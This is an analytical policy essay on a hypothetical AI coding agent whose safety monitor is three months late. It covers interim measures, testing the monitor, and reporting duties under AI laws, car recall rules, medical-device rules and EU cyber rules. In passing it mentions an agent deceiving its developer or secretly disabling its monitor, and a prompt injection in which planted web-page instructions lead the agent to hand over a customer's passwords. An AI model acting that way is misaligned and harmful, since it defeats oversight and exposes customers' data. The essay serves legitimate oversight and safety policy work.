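In July, the engineers estimated a 50% chance of finishing the monitor by the end of August and an 80% chance of finishing by the end of October. Unless they have learned something since, the chance that it will be ready by September 30 is between those figures. The request should explain what was holding up the work in July, which part of that is now solved, and what test shows it, rather than just describe the monitor as nearly done.

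Finally, the request has to include a rehearsal of what happens on September 30. Someone should switch off the risky commands on a test system and check that a customer's half-finished job stops safely. If the company can't do this in August, it probably won't enforce the deadline in September.

### Rushed and token fixes

Engineers often dislike fixed deadlines, and with some reason. An engineer with three days left may install a monitor that breaks customers' work, or one that stops little besides the planted test commands. At Davis-Besse, the threat of a shutdown order led the operator to take a similarly token measure, running the reactor seven degrees cooler. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that agencies may find it hard to verify some of the facts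 that determine the deadline.

The deadline should limit how long people are exposed to the danger. Once the exposure ends, the engineers can take as long as they need. An airline can spend a month repairing a landing light if the aircraft stays on the ground. Similarly, CISA's directive counts isolating or uninstalling the affected system as remediation, according to Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026). Wiley Rein adds that, under CISA's guidance, installing the patch is the default and agencies with severe difficulties should contact CISA.

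This reply is less convincing when the company would lose a lot by switching a function off, because the engineers then feel nearly as much pressure as if the deadline applied to them. The company can reduce the danger of a token fix by having someone outside the engineering team write the acceptance test before the work starts, and by keeping the planted commands secret. It should also expect people to argue about categories, because under the illustrative table a team gains months if its monitor is reclassified as "useful but not essential". Airlines can't change a category on the day of a fault because the FAA approved it beforehand.

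Not having a deadline also causes problems, as the fire watches that lasted for years at nuclear plants show. If a deadline is too short, someone at least has to ask for more time and give reasons. CISA plans to reassess its timelines every year, according to ExecutiveGov. An AI company could do the same, and allow more time where its engineers repeatedly miss deadlines for good reasons.

### Closing the matter

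The engineers install the monitor on September 30, the day the extension ends. The company still misses the deadline, which required a monitor that had passed its test. The company switches the risky commands off for most customers and leaves them on for a tenth, with the reviewers and file copies still in place. If the monitor works at all, that tenth is probably safer than the assessors originally required.

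Over the next two weeks, this group runs about 100,000 commands. Only about one is likely to be dangerous, so live traffic provides almost no evidence of how well the monitor stops dangerous commands. The company can use the traffic to check whether the monitor keeps up at busy times, whether it covers every route, and how often it blocks harmless work. If it wrongly blocks 1 command in 1,000, about 100 customer commands will fail. The company should find this out before everyone has the monitor, because otherwise some customers or staff will look for a way to turn it off.

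Testers measure how well the monitor catches dangerous commands by planting harmless copies of them in the live system. The assumption in the mitigation record was that the monitor would stop about 9 in 10. If it stops 180 of 200 planted commands, the true share it stops is probably between 85% and 94%, which supports the assumption. The testers have to use the model that customers now have, because the company upgraded it during the delay and the engineers may have designed the monitor around the old one.

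The company restores the risky commands for everyone and ends the approvals only then. Keeping the file copies for longer makes sense, because they cost little and would limit the damage if the test missed something. The reviewers should also stay available for a few weeks, since the company can't bring approvals back quickly once the reviewers have moved to other work.

A monitor doesn't undo anything that happened before it was working. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA warns a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so the agency wants checks for break-ins as well as patches. Under CISA's guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, agencies collect the evidence they need before applying critical patches, because some of it disappears when a computer is switched off.

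The coding agent's company can run its new monitor over the 5.4 million commands stored from June to September. The assessors' estimates imply that about 54 of these were dangerous. If the monitor finds 300 dangerous commands, the company has been taking far more risk than it thought, and some customers may have lost files or passwords without noticing. At 1 false alarm in 1,000, the monitor will also flag about 5,400 harmless commands, so someone has to set aside time to read them.

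A late mitigation may also be cancelled, perhaps because the sandbox has improved so much that the monitor would add little. The risk owner then has to reassess the risk without the monitor and record the result, because otherwise the safety case still relies on a monitor that will never exist.

The last entry in the mitigation record should explain why the monitor was late, in enough detail to show whether the same cause could also have weakened the sandbox. It should also give the first forecast beside the actual date. The monitor was due in one month and took four, and the assessors should take that overrun into account the next time someone asks them to accept a month without a safeguard.

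## What AI laws and codes require developers to report

Most AI reporting rules cover incidents. If the coding agent knocked out a power grid, the company would have to inform several authorities within days. The rules are much less clear about a monitor that is three months late when nobody has been hurt. None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States requires developers to report every late mitigation. Some effectively require a report in certain cases, usually because the delay makes an earlier document wrong.

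To compare the laws and codes, suppose the coding agent's monitor is due on July 1, 2027, the engineers finish it at the end of September, and no harm occurs in between. Suppose also that the company trained its own model, is large enough for all the laws below to apply, and has signed the voluntary agreements.

The California and New York laws mainly cover "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The EU's "systemic risk" is similarly large. A customer's deleted database falls far short of this scale, so a company could lose its only protection against deleted files and have nothing to report under most of these rules. The comparison therefore assumes that the assessors also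 rely on the monitor to stop the agent from carrying out a large cyberattack on its own.

### The EU code of practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

Under that chapter, a developer gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.2, the report contains the developer's justification for accepting the risks and lists the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the coding agent, those conditions should include the monitor not working by July 1.

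Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The code's first example is that one of the listed conditions has come about. The company therefore has to update its report because the monitor is late, even with no incident. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring developers to report a delay.

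A company could weaken this duty by leaving the condition off its list, or by justifying the risk in general terms such as "appropriate controls on the agent's actions". It could then argue that the staff who approve risky commands are an appropriate control, so the justification still holds. Leaving out a foreseeable condition would go against Measure 7.2, but the AI Office would first have to notice the omission.

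That could be hard, because the AI Office may never see the monitor's due date. The developer must describe the safety mitigations it has already put in place. The only planned mitigations it must describe are those for future versions and more advanced models, and a high-level description is enough. The code also treats information developers submit about future plans as "subject to change".

The deadline is also looser than it looks. Measure 7.7 gives the developer five business days to share a "confirmed" update, but an update is confirmed only once it has the approvals that the developer's own procedures require. Before that, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, including a full new risk assessment. If the coding agent's company confirms the update on August 31, the AI Office must have it by September 7, nearly ten weeks after the monitor was due. If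 the company takes until October, the AI Office will learn about the gap after it has closed.

The deadline is stricter when a deliberate change to a model triggers a new assessment and report, because the developer must finish both before customers get the changed version. The coding agent's company upgraded its model while the monitor was late, so if the change was material, the company would have had to reassess the risk without the monitor before releasing the upgrade.

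Developers must also make a routine update every six months for their most capable models, but they can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) haven't changed. A missing monitor outside the model might not count as a change in any of these.

Measure 1.3 covers the developer's framework, its general document on how it manages risk. The developer must reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the developer's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". One such ground is that the risks have changed materially, for example because mitigations have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. Three months of growing use without a monitor could meet this condition, although the example,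 read literally, doesn't fit the coding agent's monitor, which never worked.

In the assessment, the company has to record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. If these create a risk of further failures, it also needs a plan to fix the problem. The code doesn't require the company to send the assessment to the AI Office. Measure 1.4 does require it to share updates to the framework itself, again within five business days of confirming them. However, a delay to a monitor may not lead to a framework update.

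The incident deadlines in Measure 9.3 are much firmer.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

None of these applies if no harm has occurred. The days also count from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may take longer without a monitor.

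If an incident did happen, the developer's first report could still leave out the missing monitor, because failures of mitigations belong in the root cause analysis, which the developer can supply later. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code also covers near misses, when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to file an incident report for a near miss, but it is grounds for updating the Model Report. If the logs show that the agent started attacking a company's network and failed only because the network was down, that is a near miss, but three uneventful months without a monitor probably aren't.

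### What the AI Act itself requires

Developers can comply with the Act without following the code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The requirement for a Model Report with a list of conditions comes from the code, not the Act. A developer that hasn't signed the code must therefore address the risk from a late monitor, but has no clear duty to report the delay unprompted.

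Since August 2, 2026, however, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model taken off the market (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information that same month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered safety, security and how developers monitor models already on the market. Mondaq adds that a developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the AI Office asked the coding agent's company about monitoring in August 2027, the company would risk a fine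 by describing the monitor as though it were running.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove that it complies is a bigger danger than a fine. A months-long delay to an essential mitigation would be an obvious reason for such an order.

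The AI Office might also learn of the delay from someone other than the developer. Engineers, contractors and others who work with developers can report to it anonymously, and companies that build products on another developer's model have a separate complaints channel. An engineer who thinks a mitigation has been delayed too long can therefore report it without waiting for an incident.

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit checks. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must inform the authorities. So a provider must report a missing safeguard, even before anyone is hurt,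 if the system breaks the rules without it and poses such a risk.

These rules were postponed in July 2026 and will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The coding agent isn't a high-risk system, although a version that ranked job applicants would probably be one.

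### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

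Both laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent secretly disabling its monitor could therefore be an incident even if nobody was hurt, but a delay in finishing the monitor is not.

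California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they decide that an incident has occurred, or know enough to reasonably believe so. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A delay is more likely to require disclosure under the rules on frameworks. In both states, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose the coding agent's framework set a July 1 deadline for the monitor, and the company moves the deadline to October 1. That change is probably material, so the company would have to disclose it publicly within 30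 days.

If the company doesn't change its framework and misses the date, it breaks its promise but has nothing new to publish. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow a framework and up to $3 million for each later one, but someone has to discover the failure first. A company can also avoid such a failure by writing its framework in general terms, without naming particular monitors or dates.

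Both states also want summaries of any assessment a developer makes of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models, normally every three months. If the coding agent's company lets its own staff use the agent without a monitor and reassesses the risk, that assessment should appear in a summary. Current New York guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The summary for July to September would be due by October 30, a month after the engineers finished the monitor.

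Neither state requires regular summaries about models in public use. In both states, the main report is the one a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report includes its assessments of catastrophic risk and the steps it took to follow its framework. Upgrading the coding agent's model could therefore require a new public report during the delay. If the company had put off the upgrade, no such report would have been due.

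Developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement and renew it when the information changes materially. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safeguards. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also requires independent audits (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). An auditor might notice that a planned monitor is late if the company's framework mentions that monitor.

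### Federal law and the White House Accord

Several federal proposals would override state AI laws, but none had become law by the end of November 2026. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some of these laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects that only Congress can override state law in this way.

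A Senate draft from September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reporting. As originally worded, it could prevent a state from requiring developers to report delays to safety mitigations, but one of its two sponsors now wants to let states keep stronger rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

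For now, the main federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Its four parts are internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure problems get fixed. It creates no new regulatory requirements. The president called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

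After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Under the Accord, the internal team and then the board committee should learn that the coding agent's monitor is late. There is no deadline for this, and the company doesn't have to inform the government, its customers or the public.

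Outsiders may still be able to spot some delays. The companies agreed to announce by December 31 a "roadmap and timeline" for controls that monitor their models' alignment, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). If the timelines give dates for particular controls, anyone can check whether the companies meet them, as they can with Anthropic's public safety roadmap.

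### The three-month delay under each rule

The table applies the rules to the coding agent's monitor, assuming that no harm occurs and that the company follows the code properly.

| Rule | Duty | Does the delay trigger it? | Who learns of the delay, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 7.6 and 7.7 | Update the Model Report | Yes | AI Office, within five business days of the company's approving the update |
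| EU code, 1.3 | Reassess the framework | Arguably | Nobody outside, unless the company updates the framework |
| EU code, 9.3 | Report a serious incident | No | Nobody |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Assess and reduce the risk | Yes, but this isn't a duty to report | AI Office, if it asks |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Correct the system and inform those affected | No, because the agent isn't a high-risk system | Nobody |
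| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Report a critical safety incident | No | Nobody |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish changes to the framework | Only if the company changes the framework | The public, within 30 days |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Summarise risks from internal use | Arguably, if staff use the agent and the company reassesses the risk | The state, usually every quarter |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish a report on a modified model | No, but a substantial upgrade during the delay would | The public, by the day of the upgrade |
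| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Avoid misleading statements | Arguably, if old statements describe the monitor as working | Anyone who reads a correction |
| White House Accord | Inform the board committee | Arguably | The committee, with no deadline |

Only the first row describes a clear duty to report, and that duty depends on a voluntary code. It would not apply if the monitor weren't essential.

### Statements that go out of date

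The company's safety page, published on June 1, might promise customers that "from July 1, a monitor checks every command". This was an honest forecast, but if the monitor is delayed, the statement is false by July 2 and new customers are still relying on it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

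The company could argue that its statement was reasonable when made in June. Neither law specifies whether leaving a statement online counts as making it again. But the defence gets weaker once staff know about the delay, and it wouldn't help if a salesperson repeated the claim in August. Relying on it seems unwise when someone could correct the page in five minutes.

The good-faith exception seems designed for honest mistakes, such as when Anthropic described its biological-weapons filters in February 2026 without knowing that they were off on its contractor platforms. But the statement must also have been reasonable, which probably depends on how carefully the company checked.

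These bans don't cover a claim that the monitor protects customers' files, since deleted files aren't a catastrophic risk, but ordinary consumer-protection and contract law still applies. The RAISE Act doesn't let individuals sue over violations of it, but it leaves their other legal rights in place.

These AI laws give customers little right to be told about the delay. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must give certain documentation to companies that build on their models, and signatories to the code commit to keeping it up to date (European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*). That documentation may not cover a monitor that runs outside the model.

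The company should tell its customers anyway, because they can protect themselves. They could back up their files, keep passwords away from the agent or require their own staff to approve its commands. A useful notice would explain which protection is missing, what the company is doing about it and what customers should do until the monitor is in place.

Measure 10.2 of the code calls for the company to publish a summary of the Model Report and its updates, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can leave out details that would make its safeguards less effective if published. Both state laws also allow redactions for public safety and cybersecurity, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

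Developers can easily forget to update one of these documents when a date slips. The mitigation record could have a field listing every public statement and contract that mentions the mitigation, so that whoever changes the forecast can see which ones need correcting.

### Should developers have to report delays?

The best argument for such a duty is that incident reports come too late to prevent the incident. A regulator that learns in July that an essential monitor is missing can ask about interim measures or order a restriction, but if it learns this only after a cyberattack in August, it can mostly just investigate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI made a similar point to Soares, urging regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident.

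Companies also don't always voluntarily report problems to regulators promptly. Boeing took 15 months to tell the FAA about the 737 MAX's faulty cockpit alert. In July 2026 Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

A regulator might also see patterns that no single company can. If four developers report in the same month that their monitors can't keep up with a new kind of agent, the cause probably isn't poor project management at one of them.

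If developers had to report every late mitigation, the reports might pile up unread. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 15 developers each had a dozen late mitigations a quarter, the unit would get 720 reports a year, or about 14 a week. If only one in six of those mitigations were essential, and developers had to report only those, it would get about two a week, which seems manageable and much more useful.

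Reporting also takes time from the people who could be finishing the monitor. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to a proposal that the code require assessments of framework adherence and adequacy every six months. It argued that these would divert safety engineers into "producing redundant documentation", and that developers should instead report major shifts in a model's risk profile. The final code requires the assessments once a year, or sooner if something triggers one. But losing an essential mitigation is a major shift in risk, so the submission's argument supports a narrow duty to report delays.

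The objection about incentives is harder to answer, because developers who must report missed dates to the regulator will promise later dates, make vaguer promises or call fewer mitigations essential. Later dates can be harmless or even good. If the coding agent's engineers had promised the monitor for October instead of July, the assessors would have had to decide before the release whether to accept four months of risk, and they might have refused. Vague promises and essential mitigations labeled as non-essential are a bigger problem, and a reporting duty would probably encourage both. A regulator could limit this by requiring developers to list their essential mitigations and due dates at release, when it can still question omissions.

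A public notice that a monitor is missing could help attackers, which is a reason to report to the regulator in confidence first. California and New York already keep incident reports and internal-risk summaries out of public records. Companies may also fear that a report will be used as evidence against them. For serious incidents, the EU code recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and lawmakers could treat reports of delays the same way.

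On balance, a narrow reporting duty seems worth having. If an essential mitigation wasn't working by its due date, and its absence could contribute to catastrophic harm, the developer would have to notify the regulator within five business days. The notice would give the added risk, the interim measures, the new forecast and the name of the person who accepted the delay. A company that keeps good records of its mitigations could write the notice in an afternoon.

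New York may be able to require notices of late mitigations without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the office that runs it consider additional reporting requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could start with a small trial and drop it if the notices proved useless.

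## How makers of cars, medical devices and software give notice of an unrepaired defect

AI companies have no clear general duty to announce that a safeguard is late, but makers of cars, medical devices and connected software must give notice of some defects, often before they have a repair. The coding agent's company can draw on those rules on July 1, when it learns its monitor isn't working and must decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

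### Car recalls

A US carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, the first report needs to include only the company's name, the vehicles affected and a description of the defect. The company adds the rest as the information becomes available. In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days, according to *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), but the limit is still five.

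The company must write to owners within 60 days of that report. The letter describes the defect, the danger, any precautions the driver can take, and when a free repair will be available. If there is no repair yet, the company must still send the letter, usually called an interim notice, and write again when the repair is ready. The company notifies dealers on a schedule that it files with its defect report, as NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2005) explains. Dealers may not sell a new vehicle with the defect until it is repaired, which keeps the number of exposed drivers from growing.

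The rule's weakness is that the five days start only when the company decides the defect affects safety, so a slow investigation delays everything that follows. General Motors agreed in 2014 to pay $35 million for reporting a faulty ignition switch late, although some of its staff had known about the problem for years. Boeing's late disclosure of its broken cockpit alert had a similar cause. A deadline for reporting a late AI safeguard has a better starting point, because the due date in the mitigation record was set before anyone knew the company would miss it.

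### The Takata airbags

Owners can wait a long time between the interim notice and the repair. The chemical that inflates some airbags made by Takata breaks down after years of heat and humidity, and can then explode hard enough to throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Carmakers eventually recalled about 67 million of these airbags in the United States, far more than suppliers could replace at once. In May 2016 NHTSA scheduled the last large group of recalls in stages through December 2019, starting with the riskiest vehicles. By September 2017 carmakers had replaced about 43% of the inflators then under recall, according to the recall's independent monitor. Some of the remaining owners were waiting for parts, and others hadn't responded to the letters.

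An owner waiting for a replacement part can do little except keep driving or stop. In 2014 Toyota gave owners a middle option by telling dealers without replacement parts to switch off the passenger airbag and warn the owner not to let anyone use that seat. This removed the danger of an explosion but also the airbag's protection, so it made sense only if the seat stayed empty.

In June 2016 NHTSA urged the owners of about 313,000 older Hondas and Acuras to stop driving them until a dealer had repaired them. Tests had shown that the chance of an airbag rupturing in a crash was as high as 50%. Honda had first recalled these cars between 2008 and 2011, so a shortage of parts doesn't fully explain why they were still unrepaired. Many owners had presumably missed or ignored the earlier letters.

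A company therefore shouldn't count a notice as an interim measure until it knows how many people acted on it. The coding agent's company can go further than a carmaker by keeping risky commands switched off in each account until someone on that account confirms they have read the notice.

### The 30-day and 60-day rule for medical devices

Many medical devices connect to hospital networks, where an attacker might reach them. In its guidance *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration asks a manufacturer that learns of a security flaw to rate how easily someone could exploit it and how badly that could hurt a patient. The manufacturer then has to classify the risk, even in borderline cases, as either "controlled", meaning acceptably low with the existing protections, or "uncontrolled".

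If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can usually fix the flaw in a routine update without a special report. In one of the FDA's examples, a badly configured database lets an outsider read patients' records but not change them. The FDA classes this risk as controlled because its guidance covers injury rather than privacy. An AI company that copied the test would need a wider definition of harm, since stolen passwords might otherwise never count as harm.

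If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer has to report it formally. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, it tells customers, identifies interim measures and draws up a repair plan.
- Within 60 days, it fixes the flaw, tests the fix and distributes it.
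- It belongs to an organisation through which manufacturers share information about threats, and gives that organisation its customer notices.

The customer notice must describe the flaw and its likely effect, explain any interim measures, and state that the manufacturer is working on the problem as fast as it can. It must also promise another message about the fix. It doesn't have to give a date, although the manufacturer must document the reasons for its timetable.

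In another example, a manufacturer has no patch ready. Within 30 days, it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks and concludes that this controls the risk. It still distributes a patch by day 60, because hospitals can't leave the device disconnected indefinitely. The NRC was less strict about fire watches, some of which stood in for repairs for years.

The arrangement rewards manufacturers that are quick and open with customers by letting them skip a formal report. It also gives manufacturers a reason to rate a risk as controlled, because then neither deadline applies. The FDA guards against this mainly by asking each manufacturer to set up its rating process in advance and document it. A manufacturer that never fixes an uncontrolled risk may be breaking the law, whatever it has told customers.

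The 30-day and 60-day limits were still in place in February 2026. The FDA was still offering the 2016 text, and it told manufacturers in a cover note to check a new rule on quality management. The agency has revised its other cybersecurity guidance, which covers what manufacturers submit before a device goes on sale, several times, most recently that same month, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). These submissions must now include a plan for handling flaws discovered later, with procedures for disclosing them (24x7's *FDA updates medical device cybersecurity guidance*).

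### Europe's 24-hour rule for software

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to tell a national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that they don't have to report a flaw without evidence that anyone has maliciously used it.

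| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Countries where the product is available and, for an incident, whether someone may have caused it unlawfully |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | General nature of the problem, what the manufacturer has done, and what users can do |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | Severity, any known attackers, and details of the fix |
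| Final report on an incident | One month after the fuller notification | Severity, likely cause, and mitigations |

The 14-day period for filing the final report on an exploited flaw starts only when a mitigation exists, so this rule sets no deadline for the repair itself. If the manufacturer takes six months to produce a mitigation, the report is due two weeks later. The response team can ask for a progress report in the meantime. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team can tell them instead.

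The manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment makes it reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* describes a customer who reports an attack at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon. A notification on Monday may already be late, although manufacturers don't have to staff a help desk at weekends. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so the manufacturer needs its own record.

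The Act covers some AI products. Standalone cloud services generally fall outside it, but remote processing that a product needs to work is covered (Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). The Commission's guidance similarly distinguishes apps that people install from software they only access remotely, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. On that reading, the Act probably covers the coding agent, because customers install it, and the company's servers that run its model, but probably not a chatbot that people use only through a website.

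Even so, the late monitor alone would not trigger a report. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and the agent read them and handed over a customer's passwords, the company would probably have 24 hours to send an early warning. If the agent wiped a database by mistake, no attacker would have exploited anything, but it might still be a severe incident. The definition includes events that damage a product's ability to protect important data, though it isn't clear that it covers this case.

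It is too early to tell whether the rule makes anyone safer. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications isn't due until September 2028. The platform opened on time, but only in English and with a web form that staff have to fill in by hand, and it doesn't yet take voluntary reports of near misses (Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026)). After cyberattacks on refrigeration systems in early November, EU authorities reminded manufacturers that the duty now applies (WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026)).

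Giving notice may be hardest for old products. A manufacturer's reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act continues after it stops supporting a product, though it doesn't have to search its old products for flaws (Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*). Aurimas Bakas, who runs the company Copla, argues in Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026) that manufacturers need a register of every version still in use and who uses it, because otherwise they can't warn the right people. AI companies will have the same difficulty with customers who install an agent and never update it.

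### The late monitor under each rule

None of these rules was written for delayed AI safeguards, but applying them to the coding agent's monitor shows when each would have required a notice.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Notice to the authorities | Notice to customers | Deadline for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car recalls | The company decides on July 1 that the missing monitor is a safety defect | Within five working days | By early September | None fixed in advance |
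| Medical devices | The company learns on July 1 that the monitor is missing | None, if it meets all four conditions | By July 31 | August 30 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An attacker exploits the gap | Within 24 hours | Promptly | None in the reporting rule |

The monitor is ready on September 30, so under the medical-device rule the company would miss the 60-day limit by a month and have to file a formal report. Under the car rule, customers could use the agent for two months before the company notified them. Carmakers need that time to trace owners and post millions of letters, but the coding agent's company can email every customer in an afternoon, so it has no good reason to take even 30 days.

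### Whether a notice helps attackers

The main objection to early notice is that it shows attackers where the defect is. This matters little for a faulty airbag or an agent that deletes files by accident, but it is serious if the missing monitor would also have stopped the agent from obeying instructions that an attacker planted in a web page.

Suppose a notice leads to twice as many attacks, but customers who account for 60% of the exposure protect themselves. The remaining 40% face twice the danger, so the total harm falls to 80% of what it was. If *m* is the number by which the notice multiplies attacks and *s* is the share of exposure that customers remove, the notice reduces harm when

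*m × (1 − s) < 1*

If attacks double, the notice helps only if customers remove more than half of the exposure. If attacks increase fivefold, they have to remove more than four-fifths. When the danger is purely accidental, *m* is 1, and the notice helps if anyone acts on it.

Customers may not act fast enough. ENISA found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems (Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026)). Backing up files is much easier than patching a critical system, so the coding agent's customers would probably act faster. But if the notice is likely to attract attackers, the company should restrict the agent first and then explain the restriction.

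Makers can also tell the authorities in confidence. In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security experts objected that the Cyber Resilience Act would give many government agencies a running list of unrepaired flaws, and they feared that spies or thieves would get it. Under the final Act, the national team that receives a report can delay passing it on to other countries in exceptional cases, and the Commission has since specified the grounds for doing so (European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*). Officials may share information about flaws with no fix only with people who need it, and ENISA adds a flaw to the public database only after a fix or other mitigation exists and the manufacturer agrees. These limits reduce the danger, but attackers would still have reason to steal a list of unrepaired flaws.

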